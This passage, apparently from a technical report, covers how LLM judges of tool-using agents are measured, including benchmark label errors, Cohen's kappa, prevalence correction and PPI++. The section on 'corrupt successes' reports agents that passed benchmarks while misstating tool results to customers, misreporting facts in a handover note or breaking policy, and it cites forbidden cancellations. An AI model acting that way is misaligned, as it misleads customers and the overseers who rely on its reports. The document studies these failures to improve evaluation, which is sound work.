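The judge was wrong in the time-zone case, but in many other disputes the reference label is wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts read the full records of 496 runs from four benchmarks for agents that use tools. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%). On the retail part of τ²-bench, they disagreed on 11 of 112 runs. In those 11, the benchmark had failed eight correct runs and passed three faulty ones.

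One customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming ones cost. They cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly gave the total as $708. The benchmark failed the run because the reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included reservations the customer was cancelling. The benchmark wrongly passed another run, in which the customer wanted to return two orders and the agent transferred the call without returning either. The expected final state was an unchanged database, so the agent could pass without processing the returns.

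Vaghasiya and colleagues present their own benchmark in the same paper, so they had a reason to look for faults in the others, but other teams have found similar problems. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reports that a manual review of its 580 customer-service tasks found 101 that needed correcting before release. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the τ-bench tests, reports that strong models scored substantially higher on invalid tasks after they were repaired, because wrong reference answers had capped the models' scores.

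Wrong labels limit a judge's measured score in the same way. Suppose τ²-bench had marked 40 of those 112 runs as failures (the 40 is invented). With eight of those 40 actually correct and three of the other 72 faulty, a perfect judge would flag 32 of the 40 and three of the 72. Its measured recall would be 80% and its false-alarm rate 4%, so a team that trusted the labels would try to fix errors the judge hadn't made.

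Sometimes the program can't parse the answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B agreed with a strict text-matching program on 96.6% of 1,770 answers. Most of the disagreements were over answers the program couldn't parse, for instance because the agent had put the line in bold. The two agreed on 98.2% of the answers it could parse.

### Successes that broke the rules

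Even a correct state check can pass a run that a company would call a failure. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often this happens on τ-bench. They ran three agents four times on each airline and retail task. GPT-5 then judged each run using the policy, the task's answer key and the full transcript.

The judge made six checks that could disqualify a success. It checked whether the agent's actions followed the policy, whether its statements about the policy were true, and whether it had done what it claimed, reported data as the tools returned it, respected the customer's wishes, and answered the customer's questions. Cao and colleagues call a success that failed any of these checks a "corrupt success".

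| Agent | Domain | Passed τ-bench | Also passed all six checks | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Mistral beats Kimi in retail by τ-bench's own count and loses to it once the checks apply.

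Several of these runs would make good hard negatives. Kimi told a customer that a flight left at 5 p.m., but the tool result listed the departure as 11 p.m. It then booked the right flight, so the database was correct, but the customer would have arrived at the airport six hours early. In a GPT-5 run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but still called her a Gold member in its handover note to a human colleague. The task required the agent to look her up and leave the database unchanged, and it did both.

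If a judge flags either run and the reference label comes from the state check, the test records a false alarm even though the judge was right, because the state check doesn't assess the agent's conduct. A tester can avoid this by keeping two labels for each run, one for the final state and one for the agent's conduct, and scoring the judge against the label for what it was asked to assess.

Cao and colleagues checked a random sample of 150 of the judge's findings by hand and confirmed 134. They also read all 131 airline runs that the judge had called corrupt successes, and confirmed 124. The judge's errors in the other seven included misreading a refusal as an approval and blaming the agent for something the simulated customer had caused. The people reading those 131 runs knew that the judge had flagged every one. The paper doesn't describe anyone reading the successes that the judge passed,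 so the true share of corrupt successes could be higher than the reported 27% to 78%.

It could also be lower under a more lenient rule. Kimi got one violation because it said that basic economy tickets can't be modified but didn't mention that the customer could upgrade the cabin. Some companies would accept that omission.

In one GPT-5 run, the agent rightly refused to cancel a customer's ticket and offered her a new booking instead. She accepted, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to book. The judge reported this as a broken promise. τ-bench passed the run only because it ended early; it would have treated the new booking as a forbidden change to the database. The judge did correctly report that the agent had tried to transfer the customer to a person after she had refused this outright.

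### Settling a disputed case

Sorting out these cases required reading them, because agreement rates alone were not enough. The following procedure combines steps from several teams with safeguards against the problems above.

1. Collect every case on which the judge and the reference disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree.
2. Give two reviewers the messages, the uncut tool record, the final state and the policy. Hide the reference label, the judge's verdict and the other reviewer's answer.
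3. Have each reviewer choose "faulty", "correct" or "ambiguous" and name the step and the rule that decided it.
4. Compute the reviewers' agreement from these first answers, before they talk to each other.
5. Where they differ, have a third person read both sets of reasons and decide. If the written rule doesn't settle the case, it stays ambiguous.
6. Record the cause of each original dispute: a wrong label, an unclear rule, evidence missing from the judge's input, or a mistake by the judge.

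The random sample in the first step is important. If a team reviews only disagreements, each corrected label turns a mistake by the judge into a success, so the judge's score can only rise. Errors that both the judge and the reference missed stay in the data as correct conversations. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), which corrects a test of document understanding, has this limitation because its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently and got marked wrong. Its overall rate of wrong labels remains unknown.

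Luo and Gao run a similar process on live conversations. The judge and a first reviewer label each conversation independently, and disputes go to a stronger reviewer, who sees both labels and the judge's reasoning. Top annotators audit a sample of those decisions. Depending on the outcome, the team corrects the reviewer, rewrites the guideline or improves the judge. The stronger reviewer isn't blind, though, and never sees a conversation if the judge and the first reviewer give it the same wrong label. Wrong labels on hard negatives are most likely to survive this way.

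*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image benchmarks, gives a reason not to let a second model do the reviewing, even though that would be cheaper. Its model judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found, and almost all of those on ImageNet-A, a set of pictures selected because they fool image classifiers.

#### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two reviewers who each call 90% of conversations correct, entirely at random, will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa removes this kind of agreement:

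kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two annotators of the Singapore coffee agent's conversations provide a real example.

| | Second annotator: faulty | Second annotator: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: faulty | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| First annotator: correct | 1 | 64 | 65 |
| Total | 9 | 71 | 80 |

They agreed on 72 of 80 conversations, or 90%. One called 15 conversations faulty and the other 9, so by chance they would agree in (15/80 × 9/80) + (65/80 × 71/80) of cases, or 74%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74), or about 0.61. Most of the agreement came from the 64 conversations that both called correct. On the 16 that at least one called faulty, they agreed half the time.

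In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a judge and a person agreed on only 80.4% of 521 details in references, but kappa was higher, at 0.67, because chance agreement was much lower. They followed different rules on two points, which explained 66 of their 102 disagreements. One was whether a preprint's identifier counts as false when the paper has since appeared in a journal. A written rule on that point would help more than a better judge.

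Two reviewers can make the same mistakes, so their labels can be wrong even when kappa is high. Luo and Gao point out that agreement can even fall while labels improve, when reviewers who used to pass nearly everything begin to find failures. Late in their study, the reviewers' labels stopped differing from the auditors', and Luo and Gao treated the reviewers' accuracy from then on as unmeasurable rather than perfect.

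#### The written rule and the ambiguous label

Most of the disputes above come down to a question that the team could have answered in advance. A written rule for what counts as a failure should cover at least these:

- whether the agent should follow a tool result that is plainly wrong
- whether an honest partial answer passes (the *ToolTurns* judge failed Claude Opus 4.8 for giving a game's date and admitting that it couldn't confirm the time)
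- whether a breach of procedure counts if the customer loses nothing by it
- how to treat a conversation that ends before the agent can act, which Luo and Gao put in a category of its own
- whether one mistake can fail two criteria

In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a judge and a human annotator disagreed on the last question. The agent had arranged the wrong data in the right structure, and they differed on whether that met the criterion for structure. When an answer to such a question changes the rule, annotators have to update the old labels to match. The protocol in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a test of agents that users falsely accuse of mistakes, requires annotators to relabel the affected sample before anyone reports a result.

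Some cases will remain ambiguous. The conversation with the customer who mentions a dairy allergy and says to confirm the order anyway has no correct label until the company decides what its agent should do. The team should leave such cases out of the score, because neither verdict would be a mistake, but report how many there are and how the judge labeled them. If a judge flags 60 of 90 clearly faulty conversations and 2 of 10 ambiguous ones, its recall is 67% without the ambiguous cases and 62% if all ten turn out to be faulty.

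Reviewers can use the "ambiguous" label too rarely or too often. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), a study of machine translation from Pali, offered one label for missing context and another for a faulty reference, but neither appeared among its 300 validation labels. Overuse does more damage to a test of subtle errors, because a tired reviewer may call a case ambiguous when it is only slow to check. Maya's call, for example, takes several minutes to check but has one right answer. Requiring reviewers to name the question that the rule leaves open will keep calls like hers in the score.

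## From test results to a statement about real traffic

A test measures how a judge handles the conversations in the test set. A team usually wants to know about real traffic, such as what share of last week's conversations went wrong or whether a new version of the agent is better than the old one. The judge's rate of agreement with human reviewers is of little help in answering these questions when faults are rare.

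### High agreement and low recall

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of which broke a rule. The first row below adds a third judge that never flags anything.

| Judge | Faulty responses flagged (of 83) | Correct responses flagged (of 917) | Agreement with the labels | Recall | Recall minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
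| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 92% | 0% | 0 |
| Judge B | 47 | 69 | 90% | 57% | 0.49 |
| Judge A | 63 | 133 | 85% | 76% | 0.61 |

Agreement is highest for the judge that flags nothing and lowest for the judge that catches the most faults. Cohen's kappa is also higher for B (0.42) than for A (0.38).

Collot and colleagues recommend choosing a judge by recall minus the false-alarm rate, the measure Luo and Gao used, because this number determines how much of a real difference between two agents the judge will show. If the agents' fault rates differ by four points and the judge scores 0.5, its flag rates for them will differ by two points. This is a good argument for using the measure to compare agents, but for a quality gate, the work of reviewing false alarms also matters. Judge A caught 16 more faults than B and raised 64 more false alarms, so a team whose staff must read every flag might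 reasonably choose B.

Correlations can mislead in a similar way. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), people and two judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored 242 telecom and retail calls. In retail, the correlation between one person's average scores on ten measures and the judge's averages was 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5.

Much of that correlation comes from a single measure. Nine of the ten measures have averages between 0 and 1, while the tenth counts the turns an agent needs to recover from an error and averages around two. Without it, the correlations fall to 0.70 and 0.76. The correlations also don't reflect a large disagreement about safety. One measure is the share of irreversible actions, such as cancellations, that the agent took only after the customer had confirmed. In retail, the person put this share at 69% and GPT-5 at 43%.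 In telecom, the figures were 99% and 19%.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the judges record too few safety events, but by their own definition, a low score means the judge found more actions without a confirmation. If the person was right, those were mostly false alarms. Part of the cause may be unclear scoring rules for transfers to a human. An earlier test by the same group, *MM-tau-p$^2$* (2026), found that GPT-5 accepted most transfers as successes, including some that should have counted as failures. Its pass rates on telecom voice calls were up to 17 points above GPT-4.1's.

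The voice study compares averages, not verdicts on individual calls, so none of these figures measures recall. A person and a judge could each flag 5% of calls without ever flagging the same call.

### The same judge at a 5% fault rate

The hypothetical judge from the start of this report had a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Its precision was 86% on a test set in which half the conversations were faulty. Suppose we now run it on 1,000 live conversations, of which 5% are faulty.

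| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty conversation | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Correct conversation | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Precision is now 30 out of 125, or 24%. About three in four flags are wrong, although the judge is as good as before, because there are far more correct conversations for it to flag by mistake. At a fault rate of 1%, precision would be about 6%.

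A team that reads the flag rate as the fault rate would report 12.5%, two and a half times the true rate of 5%. A pass only roughly halves the chance of a fault, from 5% to 2.3%, since 20 of the 875 conversations that passed are faulty.

### Correcting the reported fault rate

If the team knows the judge's recall and false-alarm rate, it can work backwards. Every flag falls on either a faulty conversation or a correct one, so

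flag rate = recall × fault rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − fault rate).

Solving for the fault rate gives

fault rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate).

In the example, the correction gives (0.125 − 0.10) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.05, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The recall in the formula must be the recall on faults as they occur in traffic. If the team instead entered the invented judge's 24% recall on hard negatives, the formula would return 18%.

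The correction also requires a judge that flags faulty conversations at a different rate from sound ones. The coffee agent's gate flagged nothing for poor quality, so its flag rate, recall and false-alarm rate were all zero. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, and any fault rate from 0% to 100% fits the data. A judge only slightly better than chance is nearly as bad. If recall exceeds the false-alarm rate by 0.11, a one-point error in the flag rate becomes an error of about nine points in the estimated fault rate, which can even come out negative.

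### How many labelled cases a team needs

So far we have treated the two rates as exact, but a team only has estimates of them. At the refund desk, for example, the step judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, which would cut its precision to about 56% at a fault rate of 5%. To show that a false-alarm rate is below 1%, a team needs about 370 correct conversations with no false alarms.

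The table gives approximate 95% margins for the invented judge, assuming the judge has also read so many live conversations that its flag rate is certain.

| Faulty cases | Correct cases | Recall (60%) | False-alarm rate (10%) | Corrected fault rate (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | ± 10 points | ± 6 points | ± 11 points |
| 400 | 100 | ± 5 points | ± 6 points | ± 11 points |
| 100 | 400 | ± 10 points | ± 3 points | ± 6 points |
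| 100 | 2,000 | ± 10 points | ± 1.3 points | ± 2.7 points |

With 100 faulty and 100 correct cases, the corrected fault rate is 5% plus or minus 11 points. Adding 300 correct cases halves that margin, while adding 300 faulty ones doesn't help, because 95% of traffic is correct and any error in the false-alarm rate applies to all of that correct traffic. To measure recall, a team needs about 100 faulty cases for a margin of ten points and nearly 400 for five.

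At a fault rate of 5%, people have to read about 2,000 random conversations to find 100 natural faults. By then they know the fault rate to within one percentage point and don't need the judge to estimate it.

### Combining the judge with human labels

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies what the judge can add in that situation by comparing the Rogan–Gladen correction with a newer family of methods called prediction-powered inference. The basic version of prediction-powered inference takes the judge's flag rate on all traffic and subtracts the judge's average error on a random sample that people have labelled. If the judge flags 12% of the sample and people find faults in 4%, the team subtracts eight percentage points from the overall flag rate.

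A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and lets the judge adjust them:

fault rate = fault rate in the sample + weight × (judge's flag rate elsewhere − its flag rate in the sample).

The bracket corrects for a sample that happens to contain unusually many or few suspicious conversations. The data determine the weight, which is close to zero for a poor judge. Chen and colleagues' formulas give these margins for the invented judge if people label 1,000 random conversations and the judge reads a very large number.

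| Method | 95% margin on a fault rate of 5% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ± 3.9 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ± 2.0 points |
| Human labels alone | ± 1.4 points |
| PPI++ | ± 1.3 points |

Two of the three methods that use the judge are worse than ignoring it. Only PPI++ helps, reducing the number of labels needed by about 11%, and a better judge would reduce it further.

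Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on real human preferences between answers by Claude Opus 4 and answers by three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. With labels for a tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons per pair of models, the Rogan–Gladen intervals for the win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which makes them almost uninformative. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. However, win rates are near 50%, and the lowest rate in the team's simulations was 10%, so neither test covers very rare faults.

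*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the failure rate is below a set limit, which is closer to a release decision. The method calculates the share of conversations the judge would flag if the failure rate were exactly at the limit, then subtracts a safety margin for the uncertainty in the judge's two rates. For the invented judge, a limit of 5% corresponds to a flag rate of 12.5%. With 100 faulty and 100 correct calibration cases, the margin is 4.7 points, so the agent passes only if the judge flags fewer than 7.8% of its conversations. But the judge flags 10% of correct conversations, so even a flawless agent would normally fail.

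Feng and colleagues also derive the condition under which such a test beats human labels alone. For an agent whose true fault rate is close to a 5% limit, a judge with 90% recall must have a false-alarm rate of no more than about 3%. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, even 100% recall is not enough. Their experiments on toxic comments and unsafe answers mostly used small models, and there too, tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did better than their method. They accept the weaker performance because their method shows why a judge is inadequate, which a team needs to know to fix it.

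They add two warnings that apply to all of these methods. The usual formulas become unreliable when failures are very rare, so a team should use exact binomial intervals in that case, such as the one behind the 3.6% above. And if a team picks the best of several judges on one labelled set, it should measure that judge's error rates on a different set, since its score on the first was probably due in part to luck.

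### Why error rates don't carry over to a new agent

All of this assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge catches 90% of easy faults and 20% of hard ones like Maya's wrong booking. With the old agent, 20% of faults are hard, so recall is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%. The new agent makes fewer of the easy faults, so 60% of its faults are hard, and the same judge's recall drops to 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20% = 48%.

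If both agents have a fault rate of 5%, the flag rate falls from 13.3% to 11.9%. Correcting the new flag rate with the old rates gives an estimated fault rate of (0.119 − 0.10) ÷ (0.76 − 0.10), or about 2.9%. The team would report that it had nearly halved its faults, although the fault rate is still 5% and the faults are only harder to notice.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the general formula for this error. In the terms used here, it is

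error = [fault rate × change in recall + (1 − fault rate) × change in false-alarm rate] ÷ (old recall − old false-alarm rate).

In the example, only recall changes, and the error is 0.05 × (−0.28) ÷ 0.66, or −2.1 points. When faults are rare, the error is more sensitive to the second term. A 1.5-point change in the false-alarm rate would cause as large an error as the 28-point fall in recall does here.

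Such changes do happen. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of *AgentRewardBench* in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. An agent that takes more steps would therefore get many more false alarms, though the analysis doesn't show that length itself is the cause.

### GPT-6 Sol and the better agent

Li measured what this does to comparisons between real agents. One part of the study uses 155 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had each attempted every task four times, giving 1,240 conversations. Four judges read each conversation along with the company policy, tool calls and tool results, and decided whether the agent had succeeded. The reference labels came from the benchmark's state check.

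The judges differed widely. GPT-5 mini missed 57% of the failed conversations and wrongly flagged 19% of the successful ones. GPT-6 Sol missed only 7% of the failures but wrongly flagged 79% of the successes. Recall minus the false-alarm rate was highest for Claude Opus 5.5, at 0.47, followed by GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both at 0.24, and GPT-6 Sol at 0.14.

On the retail tasks, Claude succeeded in 71% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62%. Three judges put Claude ahead but overestimated the gap at between 11 and 21 points. GPT-6 Sol put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1), so a team that relied on it would have confidently chosen the worse agent.

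Li traced much of this to a procedural rule. The τ-bench policies forbid the agent to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, on average 7.4 times per successful retail conversation. GPT-4o broke it in only 43% of its successful retail conversations. The state check does not test for this rule. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited the rule in 32% of its written reasons. It also rejected 236 of GPT-4o's successful conversations, but never cited the rule as a reason.

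Those counts are large enough to affect the ranking. GPT-6 Sol rejected about 90% of Claude's successes and 68% of GPT-4o's. If it had accepted every conversation where it cited the rule, its rejection rate for Claude's successes would have fallen to about 61%. That drop is the most the rule could account for, because the judge may have had other reasons to reject the same conversations.

These rejections weren't all mistakes, because Li's prompt asked whether the agent had followed the policy, and Claude hadn't. As with the corrupt successes that Cao and colleagues found, the judge and the state check measured different things, and the company has to decide which one it cares about. But GPT-6 Sol applied the strict standard unevenly. GPT-4o also broke the rule in many conversations, and the judge apparently never counted this against the agent. Li searched for the judge's reasons by keyword,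 so the count may have missed a few.

Li applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to each agent's score using the error rates measured on the other agent, for every judge in both domains. The corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one in all 16 cases. The corrected comparisons were off by an average of 28 points in airline and 46 in retail, about four times as much as the uncorrected ones. Three quarters of the corrected retail success rates were below 0% or above 100%.

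#### The same problem with coding agents

Two agents are a small sample, but the larger part of Li's study supports the same conclusion. Three judges assessed patches by 35 coding agents for 250 software issues, with the projects' own tests as the reference. The judges accepted more of the failed patches from more capable agents. GPT-6 Sol's miss rate ranged from 2% to 69%, depending on which agent wrote the patch.

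Li chose 20 pairs of old and new versions in advance, giving 60 comparisons across the three judges. Without correction, the judges' estimates of the difference between versions were off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting them with error rates carried over from the old version raised the average error to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. Some of the added error comes from noise, which the formula magnifies when a judge is weak. In Li's simulation of a judge whose errors didn't depend on the agent, the correction multiplied the average error by 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the actual comparisons.

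The uncorrected verdicts were less harmful here than on τ-bench. No judge's verdicts confidently favored a version that the tests showed to be worse, but in eight of the 60 comparisons, a judge's verdicts indicated an improvement that the tests couldn't confirm. For example, after one update to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tests measured a 0.4-point drop in its success rate, while GPT-6 Sol's verdicts indicated a 9.6-point gain.

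The tests are an imperfect reference too. When GPT-5.5 reviewed patches that had failed the tests but convinced most judges, it disagreed with the tests on 23% of them. These disagreements weren't concentrated in the stronger agents' patches, so wrong labels probably don't explain the pattern. However, no person has checked the patches.

#### Labelling both versions

Li recommends that teams label current output instead of carrying over earlier error rates. The team picks random tasks, has people or a program check both versions on each one, and uses PPI++ to combine these labels with the judge's verdicts on the remaining tasks. Comparing the versions on the same tasks keeps differences in task difficulty from affecting the result.

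Using a judge saves little labelling when comparing two versions of an agent. With 80 labelled coding tasks, the interval for the difference between versions was 14.9 points wide using labels alone and 14.2 points wide when PPI++ added the judge's verdicts. The two versions mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the difference depends on the remaining tasks, where the judges were worse at telling success from failure.

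Comparing two versions can require many labels. Suppose the versions get different outcomes on 25% of tasks and their success rates differ by five points. To detect that difference on future tasks with 80% power, a team needs about 780 labelled pairs without a judge, or about 610 with a judge as informative as the typical one in Li's *AgentRewardBench* data. To determine only which version does better on a fixed set of 300 tasks, it needs 217 pairs without the judge or 202 with it.

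### A protocol based on random checks

Ameur and colleagues combine these ideas into a protocol. Adapted to faults in conversations, it runs as follows.

1. Define the traffic that the statement is about, and keep the judge's verdict on every conversation.
2. Choose a pilot sample at random, with a known probability for each conversation, and have people label it.
3. Check how well the judge does on each type of conversation, such as long and short ones, and whether each type has enough labels.
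4. Draw a second random sample that favours the conversations whose labels are hardest to predict. Every conversation must keep some minimum chance of selection.
5. Estimate each agent's fault rate from the labels and predictions together.
6. Report an interval for each agent, and rank two agents only if the data separate them.

The fifth step starts with a predicted probability of a fault for every conversation. For each labelled conversation, the team adds a correction, which is the difference between the label and the prediction (label minus prediction) divided by the chance of selection. Suppose a faulty conversation that the judge flagged has a prediction of 0.24 and a one-in-five chance of selection. It counts as 0.24 + 0.76 × 5, or 4.04, if a person reads it and finds the fault, and as 0.24 if nobody reads it. The average is 0.2 × 4.04 + 0.8 × 0.24 = 1, which is the right count for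 one faulty conversation. The same holds for any prediction, so a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

The fourth step makes the estimate of the fault rate more precise with the same number of labels. For the invented judge, 24% of flagged conversations and 2.3% of passed ones are faulty. For the best precision, flagged conversations should be sampled at about three times the rate of passed ones. With 1,000 labels, this would narrow the margin of error on the fault rate from 1.3 to 1.1 percentage points. In every thousand conversations, the judge passes 20 faulty ones, which a team that reads only flagged conversations would never find.

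If people can't label a random sample, some types of conversation may have no labels. The protocol then reports a range that covers every possible result for those types. If a fifth of traffic is in unlabelled types and nothing else is known about it, the range is 20 percentage points wide. This can easily happen with detailed categories. In a simulation with 48 types, 4,800 labels still left about a fifth of traffic in types with too few labels to use.

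The protocol also covers teams that check their results daily and stop once the interval looks good. Ordinary 95% intervals aren't designed for repeated checks. In 200 simulated audits with a check after every conversation, they contained the true value at every check in only 54% of audits. A wider kind of interval, designed for continuous checking, did so in 99.5%, but it requires that the agent not change during the audit.

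In the main simulation, the old-style correction was off by as much as 24.5 points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts, even though it used the exact average error rates of the calibration data. The estimates with random checks were off by about two points on average, compared with 17 for the old-style correction. Their errors went in both directions and nearly cancelled out over repeated runs, leaving a bias of less than 0.3 points.

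Nobody has yet run the whole protocol on real judges. The results come from simulations and partly simulated data, and Ameur and colleagues list a trial with live language-model judges as the next step. Li's audits provide some evidence for the central part of the protocol because they used real verdicts and random labels. On τ-bench, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference 92% to 94% of the time. The simulations also treat every human label as correct, which is optimistic for subtle errors.

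A team can already apply the simplest version, with one random sample and no second wave. For the invented judge, its statement might read:

> People labelled 1,000 random conversations from November using our written rule and found 50 faulty (5%, 95% interval 3.8% to 6.5%). The judge flagged 30 of those 50 (60%, interval 46% to 72%) and 95 of the 950 correct ones (10%, interval 8% to 12%). These figures apply to the version of the agent that was live in November.

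## Changes to the judge that raise its catch rate, and changes that do not

A team whose judge catches 60% of faulty conversations and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones can try to improve both figures with changes that range from a few lines of code to a new model. Some of these changes raise the catch rate only by making the judge flag more conversations overall, including correct ones.

### Checks written in code

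*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) measured how much a very small program can catch. Im ran agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, producing 2,160 conversations. The program fails a run if the task called for a database change and the agent made none, or if the agent made a change when the task called for none. Two annotators labelled 120 conversations without seeing the answer key or any evaluator's verdict.

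Im reports misses and false alarms as shares of all conversations. Dividing misses by the estimated share of faulty conversations (43%), and false alarms by the estimated share of correct ones (57%), gives the judge's approximate miss and false-alarm rates on whether the agent handled the request correctly. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the messages and the tool record.

| Evaluator | Recall | False-alarm rate |
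|---|---|---|
| Judge | 8% | 3% |
| Judge with the company policy | 13% | 0% |
| Program comparing two facts | 50% | 3% |
| τ²-bench's own scoring | 84% | 20% |

The program caught about six times as many faulty conversations as the judge without the policy, at practically the same false-alarm rate.

Im's sample contained 11 forbidden changes, such as an agent cancelling a reservation that the policy didn't allow it to cancel. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on its input. This is more informative than Im's headline result, which is that the program caught all 11. The program was certain to catch them, because a case counted as a forbidden change only if the task called for no change and the agent made one, which is exactly what the program tests.

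The program would also pass Maya's call, because the task required a booking and the agent made one. Like a state check, it needs an answer key, which live traffic doesn't have.

Teams can still divide the work so that code compares fixed values and the judge only interprets language. For Maya's call, the judge would answer one question, "Which date did the caller settle on?", and a program would compare the answer with the date in the booking call, so the judge wouldn't have to notice a one-character difference. Code can also check that a refund equals the authorised amount, or that an identity check came before an account change. Im didn't test this division, and the judge can still extract the wrong date.

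Some rules, such as flagging every argument that doesn't appear in the conversation, raise many false alarms. A team should therefore test each rule on ordinary correct conversations before using it in a gate.

### A fuller record

In Ghafouri's medical records test, adding the tool calls and results to the prompt made the judges much better at detecting errors and removed most of their false alarms. Few other changes have improved both as much, and this one only requires a longer prompt.

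A judge that has the record of tool calls can still miss most faulty conversations. Im's judge had the tool calls and up to 600 characters of each result, but caught only 8% of faulty conversations. Of the 120 labelled conversations, 57 exceeded the length limit, so Im reran the judge on them all with the full text. Agreement with the human labels rose by two percentage points at most, and the judge still passed 10 of the 11 forbidden changes. The judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small, old model, and these faults required it to apply a policy as well as compare values.

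The record also has to be complete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, judges with a correct record of which documents had been replaced did nearly as well as a simple lookup and raised fewer false alarms on decoys. When links were missing from the record, a warning that it was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three of the four judges, but also brought back the false alarms. The fourth recovered few catches. The test concerned documents, but a team that shortens tool results must also decide whether to warn its judge.

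### Narrow questions

Evidence on asking judges narrow questions is mixed, partly because "narrow questions" covers several different changes. Advani's checklist still ended in one overall verdict, and the judges stayed close to chance. With Doddapaneni and colleagues' rubric, GPT-4-Turbo reacted to far fewer harmless edits, but also to fewer factual errors. Mohammadi's instruction to check each step caught more procedural slips without raising more false alarms, but it did not help with false promises.

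The best result came from asking a single question in a new session. When Xu asked GPT-5.6 Terra only whether the evidence pointed both ways, the model found about two-thirds of the conflicts it had misjudged earlier, with few false alarms. Asking "Does the tool record support the last message?" would probably work similarly, though nobody has tested that question in the same way.

Separate questions also make false alarms easier to understand. Li asked judges in a single question whether the agent had succeeded and followed the policy, and GPT-6 Sol rejected many successful conversations over a procedural rule. With a separate answer to each part, a team could have sent those cases to whoever is responsible for the procedure and still counted the bookings as correct. But a narrow question covers only the fault it describes, so the judge still needs its free-text field.

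### Several votes

Suppose a team asks for three independent verdicts on a conversation, and each has the same chance of being a flag. The chance that the team flags the conversation depends on its voting rule.

| Chance that one vote is a flag | Flag if two of three votes do | Flag if any vote does |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 27% |
| 30% | 22% | 66% |
| 60% | 65% | 94% |

The table applies to both faulty and correct conversations. Majority voting strengthens whatever the judge already tends to do. It helps with faults that the judge usually catches and removes occasional false alarms, but it makes the judge more likely to miss faults that it catches only 30% of the time. Flagging a conversation when any vote flags it catches many of those faults, but raises a 10% false-alarm rate to 27%. If every vote misses a fault, no voting rule can catch it. This often happens with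 subtle errors, and votes from one model tend to repeat the same mistake, which is probably why three votes didn't help at the refund desk.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested voting with 14 models. The models judged comments that other models had written on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. People had labelled nearly 6,000 of the comments, from six models, and found 453 (7.6%) wrong. Most judges accepted over 96% of the good comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of wrong comments (53.5%), but it also rejected 16% of the good ones.

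A majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19% of the wrong comments. When Jain and colleagues instead rejected any comment that at least four judges rejected, the catch rate rose to 31%, with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. This rule caught about 140 of the 453 wrong comments and rejected about 250 good ones, so about two in three of its rejections were mistakes. The paper doesn't give the false-alarm rate for the majority vote, which was presumably lower.

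All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the wrong comments (a figure caption gives 29%). Even a rule that rejects a comment if a single judge votes against it could therefore catch at most about 74% of the wrong comments. It might also reject up to 42% of the good comments, because the judges unanimously accepted only 58% of them.

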